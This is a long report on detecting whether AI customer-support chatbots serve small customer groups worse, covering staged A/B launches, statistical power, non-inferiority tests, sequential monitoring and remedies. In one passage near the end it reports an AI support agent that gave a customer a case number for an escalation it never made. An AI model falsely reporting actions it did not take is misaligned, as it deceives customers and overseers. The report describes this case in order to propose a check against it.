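In both age groups, 10% of the customers who got an answer came back, so the usual repeat-contact figure shows no gap. But among everyone who opened the chatbot, 54% of older customers (108 of 200) got an answer and didn't come back, compared with 81% of younger customers (405 of 500).

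It is harder to tell what happened to the 800 older customers who never opened the chatbot. Some will have phoned, which the call records would show. Others will have understood the bill, and some may have wanted help but not known how to get it. To tell these last two groups apart, the operator could ring a random sample of those who contacted nobody. The missed-payment figures cover all 1,000 customers in each age group, so they include any who wanted help but didn't get it. But the older customers may have missed more payments even before the chatbot was launched, so the operator would need the same figures from that period.

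Recording where people leave also helps identify faults, since many exits at the login screen suggest a different fault from many exits in the queue for a human agent. Customers who never get past the login are the hardest to trace, because the operator may not know who they are. They could include bereaved people trying to use an account in someone else's name.

### What complaints can show

Comms Council UK's *Ofcom Call for Views* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Ofcom had told the trade body that it had not yet seen significant volumes of complaints specifically about telecoms chatbots and their false answers. This is reasonable evidence against a large, obvious harm that many customers blamed on chatbots, such as thousands of people having their broadband cut off, because Ofcom would probably have heard about it.

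It is much weaker evidence about small groups or errors that are hard to notice. The statement is second-hand and includes no figures, and the trade body uses it to argue against immediate new rules for AI. Chatbots were also not yet doing much. Comms Council UK describes many of its members' systems as at an early stage, and some members have a person check the AI's answers before customers see them.

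Customers may not blame a chatbot even when it is at fault. The trade body acknowledges that some don't realise they are dealing with AI. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a charge may complain about the bill rather than the chatbot. Ofcom's *Broadband complaints fall to record low* (2026) lists reasons for complaints, such as faults, billing and complaint handling, but has no separate category for chatbots and no breakdown by customer group.

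Very few complaints reach the regulator. Ofcom received six per 100,000 broadband customers in the first three months of 2026, which would be about 0.024% of customers over a year. In 2024, around 18% of broadband customers made a complaint of some kind. The years differ, but the comparison suggests that only about one complaint in 750 reaches Ofcom.

Complaint numbers this small could hide serious harm to a group. A provider with a million broadband customers would generate about 60 complaints to Ofcom in a quarter, including two or three from a group that makes up 4% of customers. If that group's complaints doubled, the total would rise to about 62, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

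Complaints made directly to an operator are more numerous, but they still depend on who complains, which takes time, confidence and often good English. If a group encounters three times as many errors as other customers but is only a third as likely to complain about each one, the two complaint rates will be identical. The operator can check whether each complaint followed a chatbot conversation, whatever the customer says it is about. It can also divide each group's complaints by the number of errors that reviewers estimate the group encountered. A low ratio would mean that the group's complaints understate its problems.

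## Comparing groups during a staged launch and after it

Reviews and customer records can show that a group gets poor service, but not whether a new chatbot caused it. To find out, an operator needs to know how similar customers would have fared without the chatbot. The most reliable way is to launch in stages, choosing at random who gets the new system and keeping everyone else on the old one for comparison.

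### From 1% of traffic to half

Nubank launched each version of its card-delivery chatbot to 1% of traffic and then raised the share. Gupta and colleagues recommend holding a new version at 1% to 5% while watching automation, satisfaction, escalations and errors. T-Tech tested five systems side by side, including its old bot, giving each 10% of eligible traffic. It then increased the chosen system's share to 45%.

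The early stages limit the damage a fault can do, but they reveal little about small groups. The table shows this for a hypothetical operator with 60,000 conversations a week and a normal repeat-contact rate of 30%. Customers without the new chatbot stay on the old one. The last two columns give the smallest change that one week of data would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Share on the new chatbot | Its conversations, all customers | Its conversations, 4% group | Detectable change, all customers | Detectable change, 4% group |
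|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 24 | 5.3 points | 26 points |
| 10% | 6,000 | 240 | 1.7 points | 8.7 points |
| 50% | 30,000 | 1,200 | 1.0 point | 5.2 points |

At the 1% stage, it makes more sense to read all 24 of the group's conversations than to calculate a rate. A reader would have a 92% chance of finding a fault that affects one conversation in ten. The operator could learn faster by giving the new chatbot to half of the group while only 10% of everybody else has it, but that would expose the group to more risk when the operator knows least about it.

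A launch can also be staged by type of request. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes another T-Tech system, which learned to handle support cases from records of what human agents did. At first it only suggested each step, and an agent accepted or corrected the suggestion. Later it acted alone when its confidence was high enough. Rare types of case stayed in suggestion mode until the team had collected enough examples.

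A chatbot's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. In one A/B test, this system cut agents' time per customer by 39% compared with agents working without it. In another, the saving was 16% compared with a scripted bot backed up by agents. If people used to answer bereaved customers' questions, a chatbot that does better than the old bot may still serve those customers worse than people did.

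### Assigning customers instead of conversations

In all their A/B tests, Borovkov and colleagues randomly assigned each customer to one system for the whole test. Both sets of customers then experienced the same season and marketing campaigns, and brought a similar mix of problems. The team also checked that the two sets had similar traffic, escalations and agents' time before the test.

Assigning conversations instead of customers could make the comparison misleading because of how this system counts sessions. When a customer doesn't reply within a time limit, the system counts the session as automated and treats the next message as a new session. Suppose it asks for a document and the customer needs an hour to find it. If each session were randomly assigned to one of two systems, half of these customers would return to the other system, halfway through the same problem. The first system's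 session would count as automated even though the other system handled the rest of the problem.

This mixing would blur the comparison most for customers who make contact often, such as people with persistent problems. Someone with four conversations would have an 88% chance of being served by both systems.

Assigning customers rather than individual conversations yields less information from the same number of conversations, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. T-Tech allowed for this in its referral trial by resampling whole customers when it calculated its margins of error. Its published interval for the rise in automation is about 30% wider than it would be if every conversation were independent, which is like losing about 40% of the sample.

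Even a well-randomised test can miss harm to customers on both sides of the comparison. In Borovkov and colleagues' tests, the same pool of human agents took the escalations from both systems. That makes the comparison fair, but if a new chatbot hands off more customers, the queue gets longer for everyone, and comparing the two systems won't reveal the delay. An operator should therefore track waiting times separately from the comparison as the new chatbot's share grows.

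The operator should also check that customers reach both systems in the expected numbers. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe this as a crucial check on experiments at Spotify, and an operator can apply it to each group without reading any conversations. Suppose it assigns equal numbers of a group's members to each system, and 704 of them get a first answer from the old system but only 563 from the new one. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 trials, so something about the new system, perhaps its login screen, is probably turning these customers away.

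### What an A/B test can detect

The *power* of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Ekstrand, Kluver, Higley and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials*, give 80% as the usual target. With n conversations in each arm and a starting rate of p, the smallest change that a test can detect with 80% power is roughly

d = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

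The 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for review samples. T-Tech's referral trial had about 17,600 conversations per arm, enough to detect a change of about 1.4 percentage points from a repeat-contact rate of 30%. A group with 4% of the traffic would have about 700 conversations per arm, enough to detect a change of about 7 points. The group has one twenty-fifth as many conversations, so the detectable change is five times as large. If conversations from the same customer overlap as much as T-Tech's automation figures suggest, the detectable changes become 1.8 and 9 points.

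This trial could therefore miss a serious deterioration. If the group's repeat-contact rate rose from 30% to 34%, the trial would have only a 36% chance of detecting the increase, even if every conversation were independent.

Running the test longer helps, but slowly. To detect a 3-point change in the group, the operator would need about 3,700 conversations from that group in each arm, which would take six weeks at the pace of T-Tech's eight-day trial.

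The firm could also adjust for what it already knew about each customer, such as how often they had contacted it in the past. If that explained 30% of the variation, which is optimistic, the smallest detectable change would fall from 6.8 points to 5.7. *Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) recommends this kind of adjustment for small subgroups, but warns that the results may be invalid if analysts use the same data to build the adjustment and to run the test.

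The formula is only a guide when a few customers account for many of the conversations. Ekstrand and colleagues used simulation to plan tests on a news platform, and an operator could do the same with last month's conversations. The operator would repeatedly split the customers at random, add an invented 4-point rise in repeat contact to one half of the group, and count how often the planned test detects the rise.

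### Why "no significant difference" isn't a pass

Suppose that, in a trial of this size, a group has 704 conversations with each system, and 211 with the old system and 225 with the new one lead to repeat contact. The rates are 30% and 32%, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.42). The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 2.8 percentage points to a deterioration of 6.8, so the operator could not conclude from this trial that the new chatbot made no difference to the group.

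Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports published between 1992 and 1996 that investigated equivalence or concluded that treatments were equivalent. In 59 of them, the authors claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference.

Borovkov and colleagues come close to it when they write that their system saved time without degrading support quality. Their evidence is that reviewers' scores, from 0 to 100, didn't differ significantly. Reviewers scored 400 chats a day, and the team assumed a standard deviation of 30 points. If each arm had 400 chats a day for a week, equal scores would be good evidence about overall quality, because they would rule out a fall of more than about 1.6 points. For a group with 4% of those chats, equal scores would rule out only a fall of more than 8 points.

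A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new system is worse by at least a set margin, M, and the data have to disprove that:

- To be disproved: new rate − old rate ≥ M
- To be shown: new rate − old rate < M

*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes a simple way to do this by calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking whether its worse end is inside the margin. In the hypothetical example, the interval runs from −2.1 to +6.0 points, so the new chatbot doesn't pass with a margin of 3 points. It hasn't been shown to harm the group either, so the result is inconclusive.

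The operator has to choose the margin before it sees the results, and should work out what it permits. For a group with 2,400 conversations a week, a margin of 3 percentage points would allow up to 72 more repeat contacts a week. A margin for critical errors would have to be far smaller.

This test is hard to pass when the group is small. With 704 conversations per arm, a chatbot that served the group exactly as well as the old one would have only a 34% chance of passing. Raising that to 80% would take about 2,900 conversations per arm, or a month at T-Tech's pace. A real drawback is that the group may have to wait for a chatbot that would have served it better. The ordinary test avoids this delay only by letting the operator launch without knowing whether the group's service has got several points worse.

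Poor data can also help a bad chatbot pass. In the earlier proxy-label example, wrong labels shrank the measured gap to 58% of the true one. A true decline of 5 points would then look like 2.9, just inside the margin. Both systems may also look equally good if the measure misses customers who give up.

### Requiring every group to pass

Spotify uses non-inferiority tests for what it calls *guardrail metrics*, measures that a change must not make much worse. For example, a team trying to increase music listening might have to show that podcast listening hasn't fallen by more than the margin. An operator could treat each group's critical error rate as a guardrail and launch fully only if the aggregate rate improves and every group passes.

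Schultzberg and colleagues show that this rule doesn't need a stricter significance level, however many guardrails there are. If one group's service really is worse by the margin or more, the launch goes ahead only if that group's test passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Adding tests for other groups can only make a wrong launch less likely.

The rule needs more data, though. Suppose there are 12 groups, the chatbot serves all of them as well as before, and each test has an 80% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 12 pass is 0.8¹², or 7%. To raise that chance to 80%, the operator could aim for about a 98% chance of passing each test. With the 3-point margin, that would take about 6,600 conversations per arm from every group, more than twice as many as before.

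### Forty groups every week

An operator that looks for harm in many groups has the opposite problem, which is false alarms. If it checks 40 groups each week at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, it will still get about two false alarms a week, or 104 a year. The chance of at least one in a given week is 87% if the groups are independent.

Several methods correct for testing many groups at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method does the same for the smallest p-value, then relaxes the limit slightly for each one after it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relaxes the limit much faster. In this hypothetical week, five of the 40 groups have p-values below 0.05.

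| Group | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| Second | 0.0021 | 0.00125 | 0.00128 | 0.00250 |
| Third | 0.0035 | 0.00125 | 0.00132 | 0.00375 |
| Fourth | 0.0110 | 0.00125 | 0.00135 | 0.00500 |
| Fifth | 0.0300 | 0.00125 | 0.00139 | 0.00625 |

Bonferroni and Holm flag one group, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three. Schultzberg and colleagues prefer Bonferroni to Holm at Spotify because Bonferroni's confidence intervals are easier to explain. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) describes tools that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, used to find groups of users that responded differently in A/B tests. Like Benjamini–Hochberg, these tools control the share of false discoveries.

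That seems the better choice for a chatbot if an alarm only leads someone to read 50 conversations, because a few false alarms would waste little time. Bonferroni is better if an alarm has serious consequences, but it makes harm harder to detect. With 40 groups, the smallest change the trial could detect in a 4% group would rise from about 7 points to about 10.

### Checking as often as you like

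These corrections cover one week at a time. Even with Bonferroni, an operator that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Checking more often makes this worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a common monitoring method that compares recent results with a baseline after every new observation, without correcting for the repeated comparisons. On two datasets in which nothing had changed, this method raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs. A sequential method, designed for continuous checking, raised them in 3%.

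One such method is to keep a running score of the evidence. Suppose reviewers normally find errors in 10% of a hypothetical group's conversations, and the operator wants to know if the rate has doubled to 20%. The score starts at 1. Each conversation with an error multiplies it by 20% ÷ 10% = 2, and each one without an error multiplies it by 80% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.89. The operator raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

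| Week | Conversations reviewed | Errors | Score at end of week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 30 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 24 |

The alarm comes in week 3, after 17 errors in 90 conversations. An ordinary one-sided test would have raised it in week 2 (p = 0.034), but only because that test doesn't correct for the operator's earlier look at the data and the further looks planned.

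If the error rate is still 10%, each review multiplies the score by an average of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. It works like money in a fair game, where a player has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. The chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the general rule, known as Ville's inequality, that a false-alarm risk of α requires an alarm level of 1 ÷ α.

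The same method works for many groups. With 40 groups and an alarm level of 800 (40 × 20), the chance of any false alarm, in any group at any time, is at most 5%. But the higher level delays detection when a group's error rate doubles, because reaching 800 takes about 150 reviews on average, compared with about 70 to reach 20.

The method is designed to detect a doubling, so it can miss smaller rises. If the true rate is below about 14.5%, the score tends to shrink, so a rise from 10% to 13% would probably never trigger an alert. Averaging several scores, each designed for a different rise, helps with this and keeps the guarantee. *A penalized online sequential test of heterogeneous treatment effects* (2024) notes that companies already use this kind of averaging in A/B tests.

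A long good period can also delay the alarm. After 500 reviews at the normal error rate, the score would be about one hundred-millionth, and it would take nearly 500 more reviews to detect a doubling of the error rate. The operator can avoid this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But then a false alarm will certainly happen eventually, so the operator has to choose a higher alarm level to make false alarms rare.

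Researchers have extended these methods in ways that suit group monitoring. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) compares groups directly, without needing a known baseline. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose new groups as they go, which would help with a group nobody had thought of at launch. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, test whether a gap is larger than a tolerance and stop when the evidence is strong enough either way. When the true gap was close to the tolerance, their test often ended without an answer. They don't claim exact error guarantees for their stopping rule, so one of the other methods is a better choice for an operator that needs a firm limit on false alarms.

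### Pulling small groups towards the average

Small groups tend to have the highest and lowest rates in any table because chance affects them most. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, found this pattern in death rates at 152 English hospital trusts, after a newspaper had named the best and worst. An operator that ranks 40 groups by error rate could likewise mistake chance variation for real differences between groups.

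*Partial pooling* reduces the problem by moving each group's rate towards an average, and moving small groups furthest. The simplest version adds imaginary reviews to the real ones. If reviewers find x errors in n conversations, and the operator adds m imaginary reviews with an error rate of a, the pooled rate is

(x + m × a) ÷ (n + m)

Suppose reviewers find 3 critical errors in 29 of a group's conversations, a rate of 10.3%. Adding 100 imaginary reviews with a 1% error rate gives (3 + 1) ÷ (29 + 100) = 3.1%. If they had found 30 errors in 290 conversations, also 10.3%, the same addition would give 7.9%, because the real reviews would outnumber the imaginary ones.

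The number of imaginary reviews should come from the data. It should be small if groups' true rates differ widely, because the average is then a poor guide to any one group. Using a hundred imaginary reviews at 1% is a strong assumption. In the usual statistical model, it means the operator expects, before seeing the results, that only about one group in 160 has a critical error rate above 5%.

An obvious objection is that this hides real harm. The group in the example may really have a 10% error rate, and the method has replaced an alarming figure with a fairly ordinary one. It would do the same to every small group, including those the operator set out to protect.

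Something like this happened with Hospital Compare, a website on which Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, published death rates after heart attacks. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, examined its method using 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals, half of which had treated 79 or fewer patients. The method pulled small hospitals' estimated death rates towards the national average, so it rated nearly all of them as about average. No single small hospital had enough data to contradict its rating, but small hospitals as a group clearly had higher death rates.

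The researchers' remedy was to pull each hospital's estimate towards those of hospitals that had similar patient numbers and nursing staff and could perform similar heart procedures. An operator could likewise pull the estimate for older voice callers towards the rate for other voice callers instead of the rate for all customers. If similar groups had a critical error rate of 3%, the pooled rate for the group in the example would be (3 + 3) ÷ 129 = 4.7%.

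They also checked the predictions for small hospitals as a group against later data. Suppose a chatbot operator has 20 small groups with pooled critical-error rates averaging 1.5%, and reviews 29 new conversations from each. If those rates are accurate, it should find about 9 critical errors in the 580 conversations. If it finds 18, the method is understating harm in small groups, even though no single group has enough data to prove it.

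Publishing more than the pooled rate also helps. In the example, the three errors raise the probability that the group's true rate is above 5% from 0.6% to 11%. That is a good reason to review more of the group's conversations, but a pooled rate of 3.1% might not prompt anyone to do so. Pooled rates are useful for deciding which groups to look at next, but an operator shouldn't use them to rule out harm to a small group, and should always show the actual number of errors beside them.

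### Model upgrades that help on average

A chatbot that was safe for a group at launch may not stay safe for that group. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several things that can change after deployment, including the model, users' requests, the search system and the tools. An operator can best prepare for a change of model, because it can test the new version before switching to it.

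Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much an average can hide when a firm upgrades its model. They gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all OpenAI models, 900 test items, made up of 500 questions on academic subjects, 100 hard mathematics problems and 300 tasks that required following precise instructions. Each model answered every item 50 times. They counted an item as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

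| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
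| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made some items better and others worse on every test. In the six cases where the average rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of items got reliably worse. When Xu and Wu shuffled the results between old and new versions 1,000 times, the same procedure found no reliable changes, so chance is very unlikely to explain the changes they found.

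The score for a whole category could also fall while the average rose. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on the knowledge questions rose from 63.4% to 65.7%, but the score on the 57 medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. The military science score fell from 54.5% to 27.0%, but there were only four questions, so the drop shows little about performance on that subject.

Xu and Wu drew one answer per item from each model and found 175 items that went from right to wrong. Over 50 tries, only 87 of these were reliably worse, and 8 were reliably better. The single try also missed 115 of the 202 items that were reliably worse. Testers who compare two versions of a chatbot should therefore run each group's requests many times.

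Whether some losses matter depends on what the firm needs. On the instruction tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking but only 0.04 points lower when the marking ignored small differences in format. A customer might not notice a stray symbol in a reply, but a billing system that expects an exact format might reject a request containing one.

The study is limited as evidence about support chatbots because it used academic tests rather than customers' questions, and Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes failed. They also gave every model the same instructions, whereas a firm can adapt them to each model. For example, when Nubank moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, its chatbot stopped looking up customers' data unless told to, and adding one instruction fixed this.

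*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search, and also found that the effect of changing the model depends on its instructions. When Gemini 3.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.8% of individual cases got worse with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. A model judge does much the same work, so upgrading it can make a group's service appear to change when the chatbot hasn't. An operator can check for this by having the judge regularly re-grade a fixed set of old conversations.

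### New tariffs and outages

Other changes affect customers directly. Suppose a storm cuts off broadband in a rural area, and repeat contact among the area's customers rises from 30% to 45%. An operator that compared this month with last month might blame its new chatbot. If it had kept a random 10% of customers on the old system, it would see the same rise among those living in the area and could rule out the chatbot as the cause.

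That comparison can miss errors that have the same cause in both systems. If the operator launches a new tariff and forgets to update the policy library, both chatbots will quote the old price. Both error rates will rise among customers on the new tariff, but the difference between them will stay at zero. The operator therefore also has to watch each group's actual error rate. Monitoring the software can give an earlier warning. Every day, Borovkov and colleagues' system counts the sessions that fail automatic checks, for instance because a screen contains something new, and alerts staff if there are too many.

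Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that their trial and the weeks of monitoring after it don't establish how well T-Tech's chatbot will cope with changes in requests, rules or other systems. Keeping some customers on the old system for longer would help, but it would give them a service the firm believes is worse, and the supplier may eventually withdraw the old model. Before that happens, the operator should save the old model's answers to each group's test requests, with 50 tries for each.

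## Deciding what to do when one group is served worse

An operator should decide which results it would find unacceptable before it has any. After launch, the team has a reason to defend the chatbot, and figures for a small group are nearly always uncertain enough for the team to dismiss them.

### Three limits to set before launch

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a field trial of an AI sales agent that used both absolute and relative limits. The absolute limits included unsupported claims in no more than 1% of the agent's audited messages and no unauthorised offers. One relative limit allowed the return rate to be at most 0.5 percentage points higher with the agent than without it. The agent kept within every limit, with unsupported claims in 0.15% of messages and a return rate of 4.0%, against 4.1% without it. These limits applied to overall figures, but the operator of a support chatbot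 would need to apply similar ones to each group.

The first limit is a ceiling on critical errors. Suppose an operator allows them in at most 2% of any group's conversations. A group with 2,400 conversations a week could then have critical errors in up to 48 of them. To show with 95% confidence that a group is below the ceiling, reviewers would have to read about 150 of its conversations and find no critical errors, about 235 and find one, or about 315 and find two.

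Teams should keep trying to lower the error rate even when it is within the allowed limit. Stoianov and colleagues chose a version with critical errors in 0.9% of reviewed conversations over one with 3.1%, although both were within T-Tech's limit.

The second limit is on how much worse a group can do than it did under the old service. Without it, a group's critical error rate could triple from 0.5% to 1.5% and still be under the ceiling. The operator should compare every release with the same baseline. If it compares each release only with the one before, five releases that each add 0.9 points would all pass a one-point limit, and the group would end up 4.5 points worse off.

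The third is a rule for groups too small to measure. A group with 20 conversations a week would take almost two months to supply 150. Here the operator can count errors instead of estimating a rate, as in the sales trial's count of unauthorised offers. Reviewers read every conversation, and a single critical error leads someone to look for the cause. The operator shouldn't automatically withdraw the chatbot after one critical error, because even at T-Tech's overall rate of 0.7%, 160 conversations have about a two-thirds chance of containing at least one. Where an error could endanger someone, as with customers who rely on a personal alarm, people should keep handling the requests until the chatbot has passed tests designed for that group.

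### When a smaller gap is worse

A limit on the gap between groups looks like a more direct way to prevent unfairness, but it can favour the wrong change.

| Hypothetical result | Group's error rate | Everyone else's error rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6% | 2% | 4 points | 3 |
| Everyone else gets worse service | 6% | 5% | 1 point | 1.2 |
| Everybody gets better service | 3% | 0.5% | 2.5 points | 6 |

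In the second row the gap has almost closed, but nobody has gained. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. An operator could do it by accident, for instance by taking a bill look-up tool away from all customers because it works badly for some. Every customer does best in the third row, but a limit on the ratio would rule it out.

An absolute ceiling has neither problem, but it would allow an error rate of 1.9% for one group beside 0.1% for everyone else. If the chatbot handles the same requests almost perfectly for other customers, the group's errors probably have a cause that developers could fix. It therefore makes sense to use the ceiling and the limit on worsening to decide whether the chatbot may keep serving a group, and to use gaps to decide where developers look next. An operator that adopts a gap limit should also forbid meeting it by raising any group's error rate.

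### Five responses, fastest first

| Response | Likely time | Main cost | How to confirm that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the group's requests to people | Hours | Staff time, longer queues | Review people's answers and count customers who give up waiting |
| Narrow what the chatbot may answer | Hours or days | Customers lose help on that subject | Check that they get an answer somewhere else |
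| Return to the old version | Hours or days, if it is still running | The new version's benefits | See whether the group's error rate returns to its old level |
| Repair the retrieved text or the instructions | Days or weeks | Specialists' time, possible new faults | Rerun failed requests, then review new conversations |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Training examples, computing, full retesting | Repeat every group's tests, then launch in stages |

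The fast responses are also the easiest to undo, so they need less evidence. An operator can send a group's requests to human agents because it suspects a problem, but it would be rash to retrain a model based only on a suspicion.

In the sales trial, a conversation cost $3.40 with a human and $0.06 with the AI agent, so moving 2,400 conversations a week to people would cost about $8,000 a week. Keeping the chatbot but having a person confirm its final step would take less staff time. In tests of T-Tech's case-handling system, Borovkov and colleagues found that human agents spent 227 seconds per customer working without it and 139 seconds when it could act alone. In a separate test, they spent 188 seconds when they had to confirm the last step and 150 when they didn't. For 2,400 customers a week, going back to people alone would take about 59 more hours of agents' time, and restoring the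 confirmation about 25. Confirmation can stop a wrong action, but it doesn't help customers who give up before the last step.

Narrowing the chatbot's scope makes sense when a fault is confined to one subject. But it fails the group in another way if customers who ask about that subject get no answer, as with the NatWest chatbot that blocks messages in other languages.

Returning to the old version helps only if that version served the group better. T-Tech's old bot made far more consultation errors overall than its replacement, so a group with a high error rate on the new chatbot might have an even higher one on the old bot. If the group's errors continue after the switch back, the cause is probably something both versions share, such as an outdated policy page.

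Before rewriting that page, the operator can give the model the correct passage for each failed request and see whether the answer improves. At T-Tech this barely reduced errors, which suggests that a better library would have helped little there. Nubank numbers the versions of its instructions, step-by-step routines and tool descriptions separately, so its team can trace a failure to one component and change only that. Gupta and colleagues write that changing one step of a routine doesn't require re-testing all the instructions. Skipping those tests makes repairs quicker, but it is risky when the aim is to protect small groups, because a sentence added for one group may affect replies to others. The operator should rerun every group's tests, and try the failed requests many times before and after the repair.

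Retraining can make a large difference. The T-Tech version that had learned from examples made critical errors in 3.1% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for the version that had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers. But retraining can change every reply, so checking only the group that prompted it can miss new harm elsewhere. In Paraschou and colleagues' experiment, training against gender bias lowered accuracy on some questions about physical appearance. A firm that rents its model may have to switch models instead of retraining.

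Whichever remedy the operator chooses, some of the customers it was meant to help may already have stopped using the chatbot. Gibson (2026), in *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*, reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 27% of customers said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A group's error rate could therefore fall after a repair partly because the customers with the hardest problems have stayed away. The operator should check that the group's traffic recovers too, search past conversations for the same error, and contact the customers who received it.

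### What happens to customers sent to people

Automatic routing to a person can protect a group if it happens early and somebody is free to help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) analyses an experiment at Alibaba with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats, and finds that the success of a human's intervention depends largely on its timing. When the worker takes over because the AI lacks some ability, the worker can usually still fix the problem. This suggests routing bereaved customers, for example, at their first message rather than after the chatbot fails.

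Human capacity is limited, though. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats the decision to automate and the sharing of staff between queues as one problem, for good reason. Suppose a specialist adviser can help 10 customers an hour, so each takes an average of 6 minutes. If customers arrive at random and the adviser is busy for a fraction u of the time, a standard formula gives the average wait:

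wait = 6 minutes × u ÷ (1 − u)

With 7 customers an hour, the wait is 14 minutes. From January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A 14-minute wait is just inside that limit. If a new routing rule adds 2 customers an hour, the wait rises to 54 minutes, including for those who already depended on that adviser.

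Routing a poorly served group to human agents can lower the chatbot's error rate while leaving the group worse off. In a hypothetical week, a group with 2,400 of an operator's 60,000 conversations has an error rate of 15%, and everyone else has 5%. The overall rate is 5.4%. After the operator routes the whole group to human agents, the chatbot's rate falls to 5.0%. Before the change, 360 of the group's conversations went wrong. If the group's callers now hang up at the rate BT's broadband and landline callers did in 2024 (14%), 336 get no answer, and if agents answer 5% of the rest wrongly, another 103 get a wrong answer. The total is 439, so the group is worse off unless enough of those who hung up try again successfully.

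To see this, the operator has to count human errors and abandoned waits alongside the chatbot's errors. It also has to check that promised handoffs take place. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Facebook's AI support agent gave a customer a case number for an escalation it had never made. An operator can catch this by comparing the handoffs its chatbot promises with the conversations that reach staff.

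Routing customers by group label may also go against their wishes, since an 80-year-old or a deaf customer may prefer the chatbot. Routing by type of request, or letting customers choose, avoids deciding for people based on who they are.

### A hypothetical case, from alarm to decision

A mobile operator uses its new chatbot for half of its customer conversations. Customers behind on payments account for 4% of conversations, and the new chatbot handles 1,200 of theirs a week. Before launch, the operator decided that the critical error rate must not exceed 2% and that performance must not worsen by more than one point.

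Reviewers have read 300 of the group's conversations with each system. They found 9 critical errors with the new chatbot (3%) and 3 with the old one (1%). The new chatbot appears to break both limits, but its true error rate for the group could be from 1.4% to 5.6%, and the difference between the systems could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Telling 1% from 3% reliably would take 765 reviews for each system. At 310 reviews a week across both systems, the remaining 930 would take three weeks.

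In seven of the nine errors, the chatbot promised a payment plan but didn't set one up. Payment plans are one of five types of request that this group makes equally often. If errors were equally likely for every type, the chance that at least seven of nine would involve the same type is about 1 in 640. The evidence of a specific fault with payment plans is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the group as a whole gets worse service.

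The table compares four choices for the next three weeks, when the new chatbot would handle 3,600 of the group's conversations. It uses an assumed critical error rate of 1% of conversations for both people and the old bot, and its figures for agents' time come from T-Tech's referral trial.

| Hypothetical choice | Extra agents' time | Critical errors if the new chatbot's rate is 3% | Critical errors if its rate is 1% |
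|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for more data | none | 108 | 36 |
| Return the group to the old bot | 38 hours | 36 | 36 |
| Send payment-plan requests to people | 61 hours | 31 | 36 |
| Send all the group's requests to people | 303 hours | 36 | 36 |

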